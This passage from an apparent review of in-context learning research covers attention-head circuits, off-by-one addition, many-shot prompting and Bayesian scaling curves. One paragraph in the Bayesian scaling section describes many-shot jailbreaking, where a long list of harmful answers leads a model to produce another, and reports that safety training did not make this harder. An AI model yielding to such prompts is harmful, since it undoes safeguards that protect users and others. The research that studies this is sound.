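Despite their name, the learning heads may depend heavily on pretraining. They tend to be in earlier layers than the recognition heads and attend mostly to the query, whereas recognition heads attend more to the demonstrations' labels. In the hidden states, the right label becomes more prominent than the wrong ones after only a few layers, long before the labels as a group become more prominent than other words. One plausible reading is that early layers use knowledge from pretraining to judge whether the review is favorable, and later layers supply the words for the answer.

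In an experiment with flipped labels, removing the learning heads raised accuracy, which supports this reading. Yang and colleagues attribute the increase to the heads' role in the original mapping, which was wrong once the labels were flipped. If they are right, these heads carry something the model already knew. The heads still mattered when numbers replaced the usual labels, but they might only have distinguished good reviews from bad ones while other parts of the model attached the numbers. None of these experiments shows a head reducing an error on the demonstrations step by step.

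In the Llama models, recognition heads identified on film reviews were also essential for several other datasets, including RTE, which has different label words. But removing recognition heads had little effect when numbers replaced the usual labels. If the heads simply copied whatever labels were in the prompt, they should have mattered for numbers too.

Yang and colleagues also conclude that induction heads mostly serve task recognition. Induction heads overlapped much more with recognition heads than with learning heads, and removing induction heads had a similar effect to removing recognition heads. This is partly because of how they define an induction head. They score a head by its attention to the demonstrations' labels, while the usual test measures copying in repeated random text. A head that attends to the labels is well placed to identify the set of possible answers.

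The paper cites Yin and Steinhardt as finding a strong overlap between induction heads and FV heads, but Yin and Steinhardt found little overlap, although the heads' induction and FV scores were correlated. They also found FV heads in slightly deeper layers than induction heads, which is similar to where the paper finds its recognition heads.

### Demonstrations against prior knowledge in images

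Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, often answer that a peacock has two legs when the picture shows three. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether demonstrations correct such errors. The questions cover the number of an animal's legs, its color, the shape of a traffic sign, the direction an object faces and the relative position of two objects. The usual answer is correct for 650 of the images and wrong for the other 510. The demonstrations mix both kinds of image and balance the answers where possible, so a model can't improve just by favoring a common answer.

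With 16 demonstrations instead of none, accuracy in two Qwen3-VL models changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Model size | Usual answer correct | Usual answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | −1.6 | +15.1 |
| 235 billion parameters | +2.9 | +27.2 |

Models from five families, each with roughly 30 billion parameters, improved by 9.7 to 30.3 points when the team combined the two kinds of image. The contrast in the table is partly because the models already did very well on ordinary images and had little room to improve. But those high scores also mean they could already answer in the right form, so learning the format can't explain most of the gain.

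Wang and colleagues describe the effect with a sum like the one in Xie and colleagues' theory, but over ways of answering instead of concepts, such as recalling the animal's usual number of legs or counting the legs in the picture. Suppose recall always gives the usual number, counting is right 80% of the time, and demonstrations lower the weight on recall from 60% to 30%, with the rest on counting. Accuracy then rises from 32% to 56% on altered animals and falls from 92% to 86% on ordinary ones. The leg-counting results had this pattern. In the 235-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 29.4 points on altered animals and fell by 6.3 on ordinary ones.

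This conflict differs from flipped labels because the right answer is visible in the query, and the demonstrations only have to get the model to use a skill it already has. Smaller models gained less from the demonstrations, and shuffling the labels had little effect on them, much as with the smaller language models. Demonstrations also helped less where the visual skill itself was weak or absent. Retrieval predicts this, but a predictor fitted to poor visual features would fail there too.

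## Off-by-one addition: a new task built from known parts

In the experiments with altered labels, the right answer usually appeared in the demonstrations, so a model could copy it. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) ruled out copying with a task called off-by-one addition. After the demonstrations "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", the query "3+3=" has two plausible answers, 6 by ordinary addition and 7 by the rule in the prompt. Models can add and can count up by one, but pretraining text probably contains few lists of sums that are all one too large. The task is therefore a new combination of known parts, like the altered word tasks that Yan and colleagues tested.

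The six models were Llama-2 (7B), Mistral-v0.1 (7B), Qwen-2.5 (7B), Llama-3 (8B), Gemma-2 (9B) and Phi-4 (14B). Each got 100 test sums with numbers from 0 to 999 and up to 32 demonstrations. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations in all six models, and Llama-3 and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight. The answer to the test sum never matched a demonstrated answer. This control matters because Gemma-2 and Mistral-v0.1 did better when the prompt contained the answer.

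One demonstration can be enough for Llama-3 to perform off-by-one addition. In an example from Ye, Ren and Jia's (2026) slides for a conference talk, the model is given only "1+1=3" and completes "2+2=" with 5. The demonstration also fits multiplying the sum by 1.5, which would give 6, so the tendency to add one has to come from the weights.

Copying is enough for some other tasks. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters label sentences "foo" or "bar". Some attention heads write the class of each demonstrated sentence into the position of its label. Others find the positions where that class matches the query's and copy the label. This lookup can't produce 7 if no demonstration ends in 7.

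### How Gemma-2 gets from 6 to 7

Ye and colleagues located the relevant heads with path patching, a form of activation patching that controls which later parts of the model receive the change. They ran Gemma-2 on an off-by-one prompt and on the same sums with ordinary answers, then replaced one head's output in the off-by-one run with its output from the ordinary run. If this shifted the model's preference from 7 back toward 6, the head contributed to the "+1". They then looked for earlier heads that fed into it. This search used single-digit numbers and four demonstrations, and the model's accuracy was only 33%. With 16 demonstrations, which they used for most later tests, accuracy was 86%.

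The table gives the process they propose for the prompt "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=". Gemma-2 has 42 layers, numbered from 0 to 41.

| Component | Where it acts | Layers | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | Each "=" | Up to about 25 | Draft the ordinary sums: 2, 4 and 6 |
| 8 previous-token heads | The answers 3 and 5 | 29–38 | Attend to the "=" just before, and register that the answer differs from the draft |
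| 6 function induction heads | The last "=" | 25–39 | Attend to the answers 3 and 5, and carry "+1" to the query |
| 4 consolidation heads | The last "=" | 40–41 | Weigh 6 against 7 |

The two middle groups have the same structure as the two-head token induction circuit, but the later heads carry an operation instead of a token, so Ye and colleagues call them function induction heads.

To check for the early draft, they converted the hidden states at each layer directly into next-token predictions. The off-by-one and ordinary runs diverged noticeably only after layer 25. In the off-by-one run, the ordinary answer's lead fell sharply after layer 38.

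The evidence for the mismatch signal is less clear. Removing the previous-token heads almost completely restored ordinary addition, so they contribute to the off-by-one behavior. But when Ye and colleagues added these heads' outputs to a prompt that only repeats numbers, such as "2=2, 3=", the change favored both the next higher and the next lower number. They attribute this to differences between the two prompts and to averaging over tokens. The proposed route also doesn't explain one of the six function induction heads, which is in layer 25, before any of the listed previous-token heads, and so must get its information from somewhere else.

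### Removing the "+1"

For the main ablation, the team replaced the outputs of the six function induction heads with their outputs on the matching ordinary sums. Off-by-one accuracy fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary answer 100% of the time, so it evidently still did the addition but no longer added the extra one. Replacing six random heads had little effect. Setting the function induction heads to zero or to an average gave the same result as the main ablation, so the effect did not depend on the replacement outputs coming from ordinary sums.

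The heads are necessary, but the circuit in the table doesn't fully explain the model's behavior. Ye and colleagues subtracted the off-by-one answer's score from the ordinary answer's score, before the model converts scores to probabilities. The result averaged 7.17 on ordinary prompts and −1.26 on off-by-one prompts. With only the circuit's heads active, it was 0.56. This recovers 78.4% of the difference between the two averages, but the circuit alone still slightly favored the ordinary answer on average. Adding six weaker heads raised the recovery to 89%, which would be just enough to favor the off-by-one answer.

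### Separate contributions to one operation

No single head carries the whole operation. To find out what each one contributes, the team added its output to prompts such as "2=2, 3=", where the model would normally answer 3. They included three weaker heads, for a total of nine. One head favored the number one higher than the input, another favored all larger digits, and others suppressed the input or the number below it. As an illustration, suppose the input is 3 and each of these effects has a size of 1:

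| Effect on the score of each answer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favor the next number | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Favor all larger digits | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Suppress the input | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Suppress the number below | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | +2 | +1 |

The total is highest for 4, although two of the effects aren't specific to 4. Together, the nine real heads also added one. When the answers in the demonstrations were too high by two, or too low by one or two, some heads changed their output to match, while others still suppressed the ordinary answer.

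The consolidation heads are harder to interpret, and Ye and colleagues say that they have only a limited understanding of them. Together, these heads favored the ordinary answer and suppressed the off-by-one answer, so they worked against the function induction heads.

Llama-3, Mistral-v0.1 and Llama-2 have similar groups of heads, although the consolidation heads in Mistral-v0.1 are weaker. In Llama-2, the combined effect of the function induction heads is closer to adding two than adding one, which may explain why the model's accuracy on single-digit sums was only 6%. These heads don't overlap with Llama-2's FV heads, which are all before layer 20. The function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, perhaps because the model has to compute the ordinary sum first.

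### The same heads in other tasks

Ye and colleagues tested whether Gemma-2 uses the same six heads when the familiar first step is something other than addition. In shifted multiple choice, the model answers an exam question and then shifts the answer by one letter, so B becomes C. In a Caesar cipher, it replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Removing the six heads reduced accuracy on both tasks, for example to 12% on one exam subject and 36% on a cipher with a shift of two. Accuracy fell to nearly zero when the team also removed the three weaker heads.

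Gemma-2 did the cipher reasonably well only for shifts of −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 and 13. Its success at 13 probably comes from pretraining, since people often use that shift online to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. A learner that worked out the shift from the demonstrations alone should do about as well at 12 as at 13.

Base-8 addition shows what happens when the second step is conditional. Base 8 uses only the digits 0 to 7, so the usual sum is sometimes right and sometimes needs adjusting. The team ran 100 prompts of each of three kinds, with 32 demonstrations per prompt:

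| Example | Ordinary sum | Base-8 sum | Digits to change | Correct pattern of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60+16 | 76 | 76 | None | 93% |
| 13+35 | 48 | 50 | Both | 16% |
| 25+16 | 41 | 43 | Last only | 14% |

The model mostly gave the ordinary sum, which is right in the first case. With the function induction heads removed, the model never changed a digit in any of the three cases. So the heads produce the few adjustments the model makes, but not the rule for when to make them. Overall accuracy would hide this failure, because the ordinary sum is often correct in base 8 too.

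### Composition of known parts

Gemma-2 is unlikely to be retrieving off-by-one addition as a whole stored task. It computes the ordinary answer before changing it, and the change depends on heads that also shift letters. A stored task would not need to have these separate steps or share heads with letter shifting.

The view that the model retrieves known parts and combines them fits much better. In *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2024) call this intermediate view structured task selection. On this view, the demonstrations select a sequence of known operations, and the sequence itself can be new. The model gets addition and the "+1" from pretraining, and the prompt supplies the instruction to combine them.

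Li and colleagues tested the view by replacing the labels in text-classification tasks with random words, so a model has to classify the text and convert the usual label into the new word. LLaMA2-70B started near chance but scored above 80% with enough demonstrations. Across 500 random conversions, the model's score on the whole task correlated modestly (0.34 to 0.42) with its score on the conversion alone. Composition predicts this correlation, but almost any other method of solving the task would also have to learn the conversion.

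Their comparison of familiar and arbitrary conversions is more informative. On a dataset with many classes, LLaMA2-70B scored 95.8% when each label was replaced by a synonym, 84.5% when it was replaced by an antonym and 59.8% when it was replaced by a random word. Every test pair had appeared in the demonstrations, so an exact lookup would have done equally well on all three. A linear predictor trained by gradient descent on the same pairs scored 99.9% on the random words, and its successes and failures were unrelated to those of LLaMA2-70B.

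A model trained on the parts of a task may still fail to combine them or select the right one. In a preliminary experiment, Ye and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on an equal mix of ordinary and off-by-one addition. It scored 54% on ordinary addition and 42% on off-by-one, so it apparently failed to use the demonstrations to tell the two tasks apart. Another network, trained on ordinary and off-by-two addition, scored 76% on off-by-one addition, which it had never seen, but only 16% and 11% on the two tasks it was trained on. It seems to have averaged them. A high score on an unseen task can therefore be an accident of training, and doesn't by itself show that the model learned from the prompt.

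### Mismatch as a gradient error

The mismatch that the previous-token heads seem to register resembles the error term in a gradient step. Ye and colleagues don't make this comparison, so it is an inference from their results. Suppose a predictor answers s + b, where s is the ordinary sum and b is an adjustable offset that starts at 0. Its loss on the two demonstrations is

L(b) = ½[(2 + b − 3)² + (4 + b − 5)²]

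At b = 0 the gradient is −1 − 1 = −2. With a step size of 0.5, one step takes b to 1, and the answer to 3+3 becomes 7.

A model that chooses among stored operations would need the same information. An answer that exceeds the draft by one is evidence for "+1" over "+0" or "+2", so a mismatch signal is compatible with either method. Repeated fitting would produce a more specific pattern. With a step size of 0.25, the first step would set b to 0.5, leaving an error of 0.5 on each demonstration for the next step to correct. Ye and colleagues found heads that seem to compare the answers with the original draft, but their experiments don't show later heads comparing them with a partly corrected one.

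The closest thing to such evidence comes from a simpler task in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Its prompts looked like "5→8, 1→4, 2→", where the model has to infer that it should add an offset of 3. With five demonstrations and offsets from 1 to 30, Llama-3-8B-instruct was right 87% of the time. Removing the offset information from three of its 1,024 heads cut its accuracy to 43%. Each demonstration contributed a signal for its own offset, mostly at the answer token, even when the offsets in a prompt conflicted.

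The strengths of these signals were mostly negatively correlated between demonstrations. Hu and colleagues interpret this as self-correction, in which later demonstrations suppress errors in the signals from earlier ones. Self-correction is closer to error-driven learning than a plain average is, but these correlations don't show that the model computes a remaining error and reduces it step by step.

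How the model represents the offset also makes it less likely that it simply fits b. Hu and colleagues found that the three heads encode the offset with repeating patterns, much as models represent numbers in ordinary arithmetic. One direction encodes only whether the offset is odd or even. If half the demonstrations add 1 and half add 3, the least-squares offset is 2, but their average signal along this direction still indicates an odd number. A model that selects known operations should split its answers between +1 and +3, while one that fits b should favor +2. Mixed prompts would therefore distinguish the two methods better than consistent demonstrations can.

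### A task with no familiar parts

Success on a task with no familiar parts would be much stronger evidence for a general learning method, because the model would have no known parts to combine. Li and colleagues came close to such a test by changing the inputs instead of the labels. They applied a fixed rule to all the text, including words such as "Review", so that the model could no longer use what it knew about language. LLaMA2-70B stayed near or below chance, even when demonstrations filled its whole input. A simple classifier that counted tokens learned something from the same examples, but it scored only about 50%, compared with 41% for guessing, so the task was hard for any learner with so little data. Llama-3-8B's failure on random linear maps may also reflect the difficulty of the task.

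It is also difficult to show that a task has no familiar parts. Li and colleagues found that chains of synonyms can turn "positive" into "tang" and "negative" into "or", which look like random substitutions. LLaMA2-70B learned such mappings with scores above 90%, though it generally did worse as the chains got longer. If a model could combine any number of known operations, almost every task it learned would count as a composition, and no result could refute the hypothesis. The hypothesis is therefore testable only if it limits how many operations a model can combine. Gemma-2's trouble with base-8 addition suggests that this limit is low for some models.

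## Hundreds of demonstrations

GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, so early experiments used short prompts. Many later models accept more than 100,000 tokens, enough for "many-shot" prompts with hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. These distinguish the two explanations better than short prompts do, because strict task retrieval predicts that performance will plateau early as demonstrations are added, and strict implicit optimization does not.

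### Three predicted curves

Suppose a model chooses between two known tasks. The prior odds are nine to one against the right one, and each demonstration is twice as likely under the right task as under the wrong one. The model always fails if it picks the wrong task, and it also gets 10% of queries wrong when it picks the right one. After n demonstrations, its error rate is

0.1 + 0.9 × 9/(9 + 2^n)

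Once 2^n is much larger than 9, each further demonstration roughly halves the second term. The error therefore falls exponentially to 10% and stays there.

Now suppose a model has to fit d unknown numbers, such as the typical price of each of d kinds of product, and each demonstration gives one noisy price. With n demonstrations spread evenly, each kind has n/d prices. Averaging k equally noisy values divides the variance of the error by k, so the squared error is the noise variance times d/n. If the predictor starts from a normal prior whose variance equals that of the noise, its squared error, as a share of what it was with no demonstrations, is

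d/(n + d)

which is close to d/n when n is large. A linear function with d unknown coefficients follows about the same rule.

A model that copies from similar demonstrations needs at least one that resembles the query. If there are 100 equally common kinds of query and n demonstrations are chosen at random, the chance that none matches the query is 0.99^n.

| | Assumptions | n = 5 | n = 50 | n = 500 |
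|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a known task | Two tasks, 10% error on the right one | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Fitting | 50 unknown numbers | 95% | 50% | 9% |
| Copying | 100 equally common kinds of query | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |

The fitting row gives squared error and the other two give error rates, so only the shapes of the three curves are comparable. With five demonstrations, the fitting error is 95% because the error has halved for five of the 50 numbers and is unchanged for the rest.

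Different assumptions can make the curves hard to tell apart. If half of all queries come from 10 common kinds and the other half from 1,000 rare ones, the copying error is 89%, 53% and 39%, which could be mistaken for a plateau. Choosing a task can also be slow. If each demonstration favors the right task by only 1%, the odds don't become even until about the 221st demonstration.

As in the regression experiments, a curve that fits can't show whether a model uses gradient descent, because the generalizing predictor has the same curve.

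### Classification with many labels

An early study of such prompts, *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* by Agarwal and colleagues (2024), used Google's Gemini 1.5. According to Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, it found improvements over few-shot prompts in both classification and text generation. Bertsch and colleagues ran similar tests on open models with about seven billion parameters, including three versions of Llama-2 with different input limits. They averaged results over ten random sets of demonstrations and allowed the models to answer only with valid labels. The best accuracies in percent were:

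| Dataset | Labels | 4,000-token limit | 32,000-token limit | 80,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (questions) | 6 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 90.0 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 61.4 | 75.6 | 77.2 |
| NLU (voice commands) | 68 | 76.9 | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 56.4 | 82.4 | 88.1 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 60.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 |

The versions with longer limits also had extra training, so demonstrations may not account for the whole difference between columns. Comparing results within one version avoids this problem. In the 80,000-token version, going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised accuracy by 36.8 points on average and by as much as 50.8.

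A model that only copied labels from its prompt should improve greatly with more demonstrations on datasets like these, because it could not answer a query whose label was missing from the demonstrations. If the 77 banking labels were equally common, ten random demonstrations would leave at least 87% of them unseen, and 50 would leave about half.

If models copy from similar demonstrations, careful selection should also matter less in longer prompts, because a large random set will include similar examples anyway. On Banking-77, choosing demonstrations that shared words with the query beat random choice by 51.5 points with one demonstration but only 4.9 points with 1,500. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On TREC-fine, accuracy with similar demonstrations hardly changed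 after the first 50, while accuracy with random ones was still rising at 200.

Bertsch and colleagues then tested whether the demonstrations need to attend to one another. They divided the demonstrations into blocks and let each one attend only to its own block, the two blocks before it and the first block in the prompt. The query could still attend to everything. On Banking-77, with the 32,000-token Llama-2, blocks of 50 demonstrations recovered 95% of the accuracy of full attention. With blocks of at least about ten, adding more blocks raised accuracy sharply, although each demonstration still had only local context. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that long prompts help mainly because the model can retrieve more relevant examples, not because it works out a better boundary between the classes.

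Attention with blocks of 50 is only loosely "local", since the last demonstration in the prompt could attend to up to 199 others. Information can also travel further over several layers, because each block can pass on information from earlier ones. The test therefore shows that the model doesn't need direct attention across the whole prompt, but it may still need to combine information from distant demonstrations.

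Even so, the result fits poorly with gradient descent that takes many steps. In the linear-attention construction, the first step from a weight of zero needs no attention between demonstrations, but every later step corrects each demonstration using all the others. Restricting attention to local blocks would limit those corrections to a sample of the demonstrations. The result fits better with copying, or with a single averaging step. It also resembles the earlier finding that averaging task operators from separate batches of eight demonstrations can work better than using one long prompt.

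Copying alone doesn't explain all the results either. With blocks of fewer than ten demonstrations, accuracy was close to zero. Sorting 1,169 Clinic-150 demonstrations by label lowered accuracy by 25.7 points, but their order should not matter if the model is only looking up answers. Demonstrations seem to work well only when examples with other labels are nearby, perhaps because the model uses those examples to establish what distinguishes the classes before it applies the demonstrations to the query.

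Larger models gained less from very long prompts. Bertsch and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B with 50 to 3,000 Clinic-150 demonstrations, and both improved at first but leveled off early. The models could give any answer, including invalid labels, and part of their gain came from producing fewer of these. Both models are now old, and the team ran each prompt size only once.

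Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) offer indirect support for the optimization view in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*. For each training example, they computed the gradient it would contribute to fine-tuning a short learned prefix in a small model. They picked sets of 4 to 128 examples whose average gradient was close to that of the full training set. As demonstrations, these sets beat random ones by about 4% on Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, and by about 2% on five closed models. But a set that matches the full data is probably also varied and representative, which would help a model that copies.

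### A fast drop, then a slow one

As in Wakayama and Suzuki's theory, a model could first identify a familiar kind of task and then fit the details. In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, Lin and Lee (2024) work out what an ideal Bayesian predictor would do if its pretraining tasks formed groups of linear functions with similar weights. Demonstrations change the probability the predictor assigns to each group (reweighting) and move the center of each group toward the function in the prompt (shifting).

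With a single weight, a group's center moves from c to

(c + δ Σ xᵢyᵢ)/(1 + δ Σ xᵢ²)

where δ is the variance of weights within a group divided by the noise variance. Suppose two equally likely groups have centers at 1 and −1, and δ is 0.01. As in the earlier example, let every input be 1 and every output 2, so the right weight is 2.

| Demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
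| Estimated weight | 0 | 0.97 | 1.05 | 1.33 | 1.83 |
| Squared error | 4 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.03 |

One demonstration is enough to identify the group, but it then takes hundreds to move the estimate from 1 to nearly 2. The same Bayesian calculation would therefore look like task retrieval in an experiment that stopped at five demonstrations, and like fitting in one that compared 50 with 500.

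The theory also explains why error sometimes rises before it falls. If the inputs resemble those of the wrong group, a few demonstrations can raise that group's probability and make predictions worse. GPT-3's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, was 76.2% with no demonstrations, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. In Lin and Lee's translation example, GPT-3.5 was given an English question with its Korean translation, then a second English question. It answered the second question in Korean instead of translating it.

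They also tested GPT-4 on a biased form of addition, in which every demonstrated answer departs from the true sum. From the error rates they report, the shares of answers that followed each rule were:

| Demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | 25.0% | 63.8% | 66.1% | 50.7% | 20.7% | 14.9% |
| Biased addition | 0.0% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 39.5% | 75.6% | 83.2% |

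GPT-4 first recognized the task as addition and then switched to the rule in the prompt. Lin and Lee interpret this second stage as shifting. GPT-4 could also have been late to select a known but improbable combination of operations, such as adding and then adjusting the answer, which is how Gemma-2 seems to do off-by-one addition.

Random labels should therefore help only up to a point, because a few are enough to identify the task but a long list moves the predictor toward a useless rule. Min and colleagues found little harm from random labels with up to 32 demonstrations. When Lin and Lee tested longer prompts on newer models such as Mistral 7B, error rates with random labels eventually rose.

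Like the theory of Xie and colleagues, this one assumes a perfectly trained predictor and doesn't explain how a transformer would compute the answer. It also assumes linear functions and noise-free labels in the prompt.

### Fitting a Bayesian curve

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fit the task-retrieval curve directly to models' behavior. In the version with one right task and one alternative, the probability of the next correct example after n demonstrations is

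(P₊^(Kn+1) ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn+1) ρ₋) / (P₊^(Kn) ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn) ρ₋)

Here ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the priors of the two tasks, and P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities the tasks assign to a correct example. K is a fitted constant for the number of Bayesian updates per demonstration.

If the right task has a prior of 0.1, P₊ is 0.8, P₋ is 0.2 and K is 1, the probability starts at 0.26, reaches 0.58 after two demonstrations and is within 0.01 of its ceiling of 0.8 after five. If K is 0.1, getting that close to the ceiling takes 50 demonstrations. Changing K changes how many demonstrations the rise takes, but not the curve's shape or ceiling.

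Arora and colleagues compared this formula with two power laws and a logistic curve on small transformers trained on GINC, the synthetic text created by Xie and colleagues. The errors below are relative to the average probability.

| Formula | Fitted to the whole curve | Fitted to the first 5%, tested on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 |
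| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 |

All four formulas fit the whole curve about equally well, so a good fit of this kind is weak evidence about the mechanism. The Bayesian formula is best at predicting the rest of the curve from its beginning. Its fitted priors were also roughly uniform, which matches how the team generated the training text. But GINC contains only five tasks, and every test prompt came from one of them, which is the situation most favorable to task retrieval.

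The team also applied the formula to language models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They reported that its predictions were accurate on ordinary benchmarks and on many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long list of harmful answers gets a model to give another. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that safety training lowered the prior probability of harmful behavior but did not make it harder to learn from the prompt. On this account, enough demonstrations will always outweigh the training.

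### Evidence that grows more slowly than the prompt

A constant K gives the hundredth demonstration as much influence as the first. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that they needed a discount that grows with the length of the prompt. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 questions about whether it would say a given statement, each answered as a particular persona would answer. They measured how often it then answered a new question in character. They also steered the model by adding a vector for the persona to its activations. Their formula for the log odds of the persona is

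b + am + γN^(1−α)

where b is the log prior odds, m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of demonstrations, and a, γ and α are fitted constants. Steering changes the starting point, and demonstrations add evidence.

For an ideal Bayesian who treats the demonstrations as independent, α would be zero, and the log odds would on average grow linearly with the number of demonstrations, N. With α at 0.5, evidence grows with the square root of N, so the first 100 demonstrations count for as much as the next 300. Suppose b is −6, γ is 1 and there is no steering. The ideal Bayesian reaches even odds after 6 demonstrations and goes from 10% to 90% belief between about 4 and 8. With α at 0.5, reaching even odds takes 36 demonstrations, and belief goes from 10% to 90% between about 14 and 67.

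Bigelow and colleagues based the discount on earlier findings that language models' loss falls as a power of context length, rather than deriving it from Bayes' rule. Predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 at steering strengths held out of the fitting. But updating with the discount departs from ideal updating on independent examples, so the result supports only a looser form of Bayesian inference.

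The discount may still be sensible for text, because a hundred statements by one person are not a hundred independent pieces of evidence. A predictor that accounted for this would learn less from each new statement. Averaging in attention heads could have a similar effect for a less rational reason.

The GPT-4 addition results have the same pattern. If the odds are the ratio of biased to ordinary answers, each added demonstration raised the log odds by about 1.3 between two and four demonstrations, 0.4 between four and eight, and 0.05 between eight and 16. This is a rough calculation on averages over many prompts, but Bayesian updating on equally informative demonstrations would have raised the log odds by the same amount each time.

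Personas therefore fit the curve for choosing a known task, though the discount stretches that curve over more demonstrations. The model must already be able to answer in character, and the demonstrations only have to overcome a low prior. Yan and colleagues found a similarly gradual rise in the internal coefficients for a persona.

Flipped labels followed the same formula. Bigelow and colleagues used a task from Agarwal's study that swaps the meanings of the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" for sentences about finance. The correlation was 0.96, though the model needed many more demonstrations than it did for the personas. If evidence keeps accumulating at a falling rate, the plateau that Kossen and colleagues saw with flipped labels could be a slow part of a curve that continues beyond their models' input limits. Llama-3.1-70B adopted personas after only a few demonstrations,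 so a change that takes a hundred demonstrations in one model may take far fewer in a larger one.

### Tables of numbers

Numerical data without meaningful names are a better test of fitting, because a model can't recognize the task from the words. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *MachineLearningLM* that ordinary language models usually stop improving on such data after a handful of demonstrations, and cite Agarwal's study for the view that these models tend to imitate the nearest example. The researchers therefore trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct further on about three million synthetic classification tasks. Each task came from a different randomly generated system of causes and effects and had 5 to 50 input features and up to 1,024 demonstrations.

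The trained model's accuracy on real tables from finance, physics, biology and medicine rose steadily as the number of demonstrations increased from 8 to 1,024. With up to 512 demonstrations, its accuracy was within 2% of that of a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees and must be fitted separately to each table. It clearly beat a nearest-neighbor classifier. In prompts with many demonstrations, it outperformed GPT-5-mini and other general models by about 15% on average.

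This result is the closest match to the fitting curve, since the tables were new, the prompts left out the feature names, and copying the nearest example did worse. It also agrees with the regression experiments, in which training on more tasks changed a network from retrieving to generalizing. It shows that a seven-billion-parameter language model can learn to do this in context, but the ability came from special training, so the result doesn't show what ordinary pretraining produces. Early in that training, the model also imitated a random forest, which doesn't work by gradient descent.

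### Worked solutions

None of the three curves describes performance on math problems well when the demonstrations include worked solutions. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on prompts with up to 128 worked solutions. Classification without worked solutions improved steadily with more demonstrations. On math and on questions about detective stories, models without special training in reasoning, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, gave unstable results and often got worse. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, tended to improve.

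Even for reasoning models the trend is uneven. With the demonstrations in their original order, accuracies in percent were:

| Task and model | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry, Qwen3-14B | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Geometry, GPT-5.2 | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| Number theory, Qwen3-14B | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Number theory, GPT-5.2 | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
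| Detective stories, Qwen3-14B | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| Detective stories, GPT-5.2 | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |

Qwen3-14B's whole gain in geometry came between 64 and 128 demonstrations, and GPT-5.2 gained nothing there.

Copying from similar examples doesn't explain the gains that did occur. Choosing demonstrations whose questions resembled the query helped on Banking-77. On the reasoning tasks, it did worse than using dissimilar or unselected demonstrations, possibly because two geometry problems, for example, can look alike but need different methods.

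To test whether models use the solutions in demonstrations, Chung and colleagues kept every question and final answer but replaced all the solutions with the one from the first demonstration. With 16 demonstrations, this made no consistent difference. With 128, accuracy in geometry fell from 73.1% to 70.6% for Qwen3-14B and from 67.0% to 65.8% for Qwen3-8B. The researchers take this as evidence that the models absorb procedures from the prompt. But Qwen3-8B had scored 57.6% with 16 demonstrations, so it kept most of its gain from the extra demonstrations even when nearly all the solutions belonged to a different problem. Much of the benefit must come from something else, such as the questions and answers or the general form of a solution. Models also did better with solutions they had written themselves than with those supplied with the dataset, even when some of their own final answers were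 wrong.

In Bertsch's classification experiments, shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed less than half as many answers as shuffling ten. With worked solutions, however, accuracy varied more between random orders as the prompt got longer. Chung and colleagues represented each demonstration as a point in an embedding space and ordered the demonstrations to avoid sharp turns in the path from one to the next. This raised GPT-5.2's geometry score by 5.4 points with 64 demonstrations, but by only 0.2 with 128.

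They describe the process as learning during the forward pass, without gradients, from a sequence that works like a curriculum. The three predicted curves are based on the assumption that a demonstration contributes the same amount whatever comes before it, so they cannot represent the effect of a curriculum. Reasoning models also write many tokens before they answer and can attend to the demonstrations at each one, so their results may not reflect what a single forward pass can learn.
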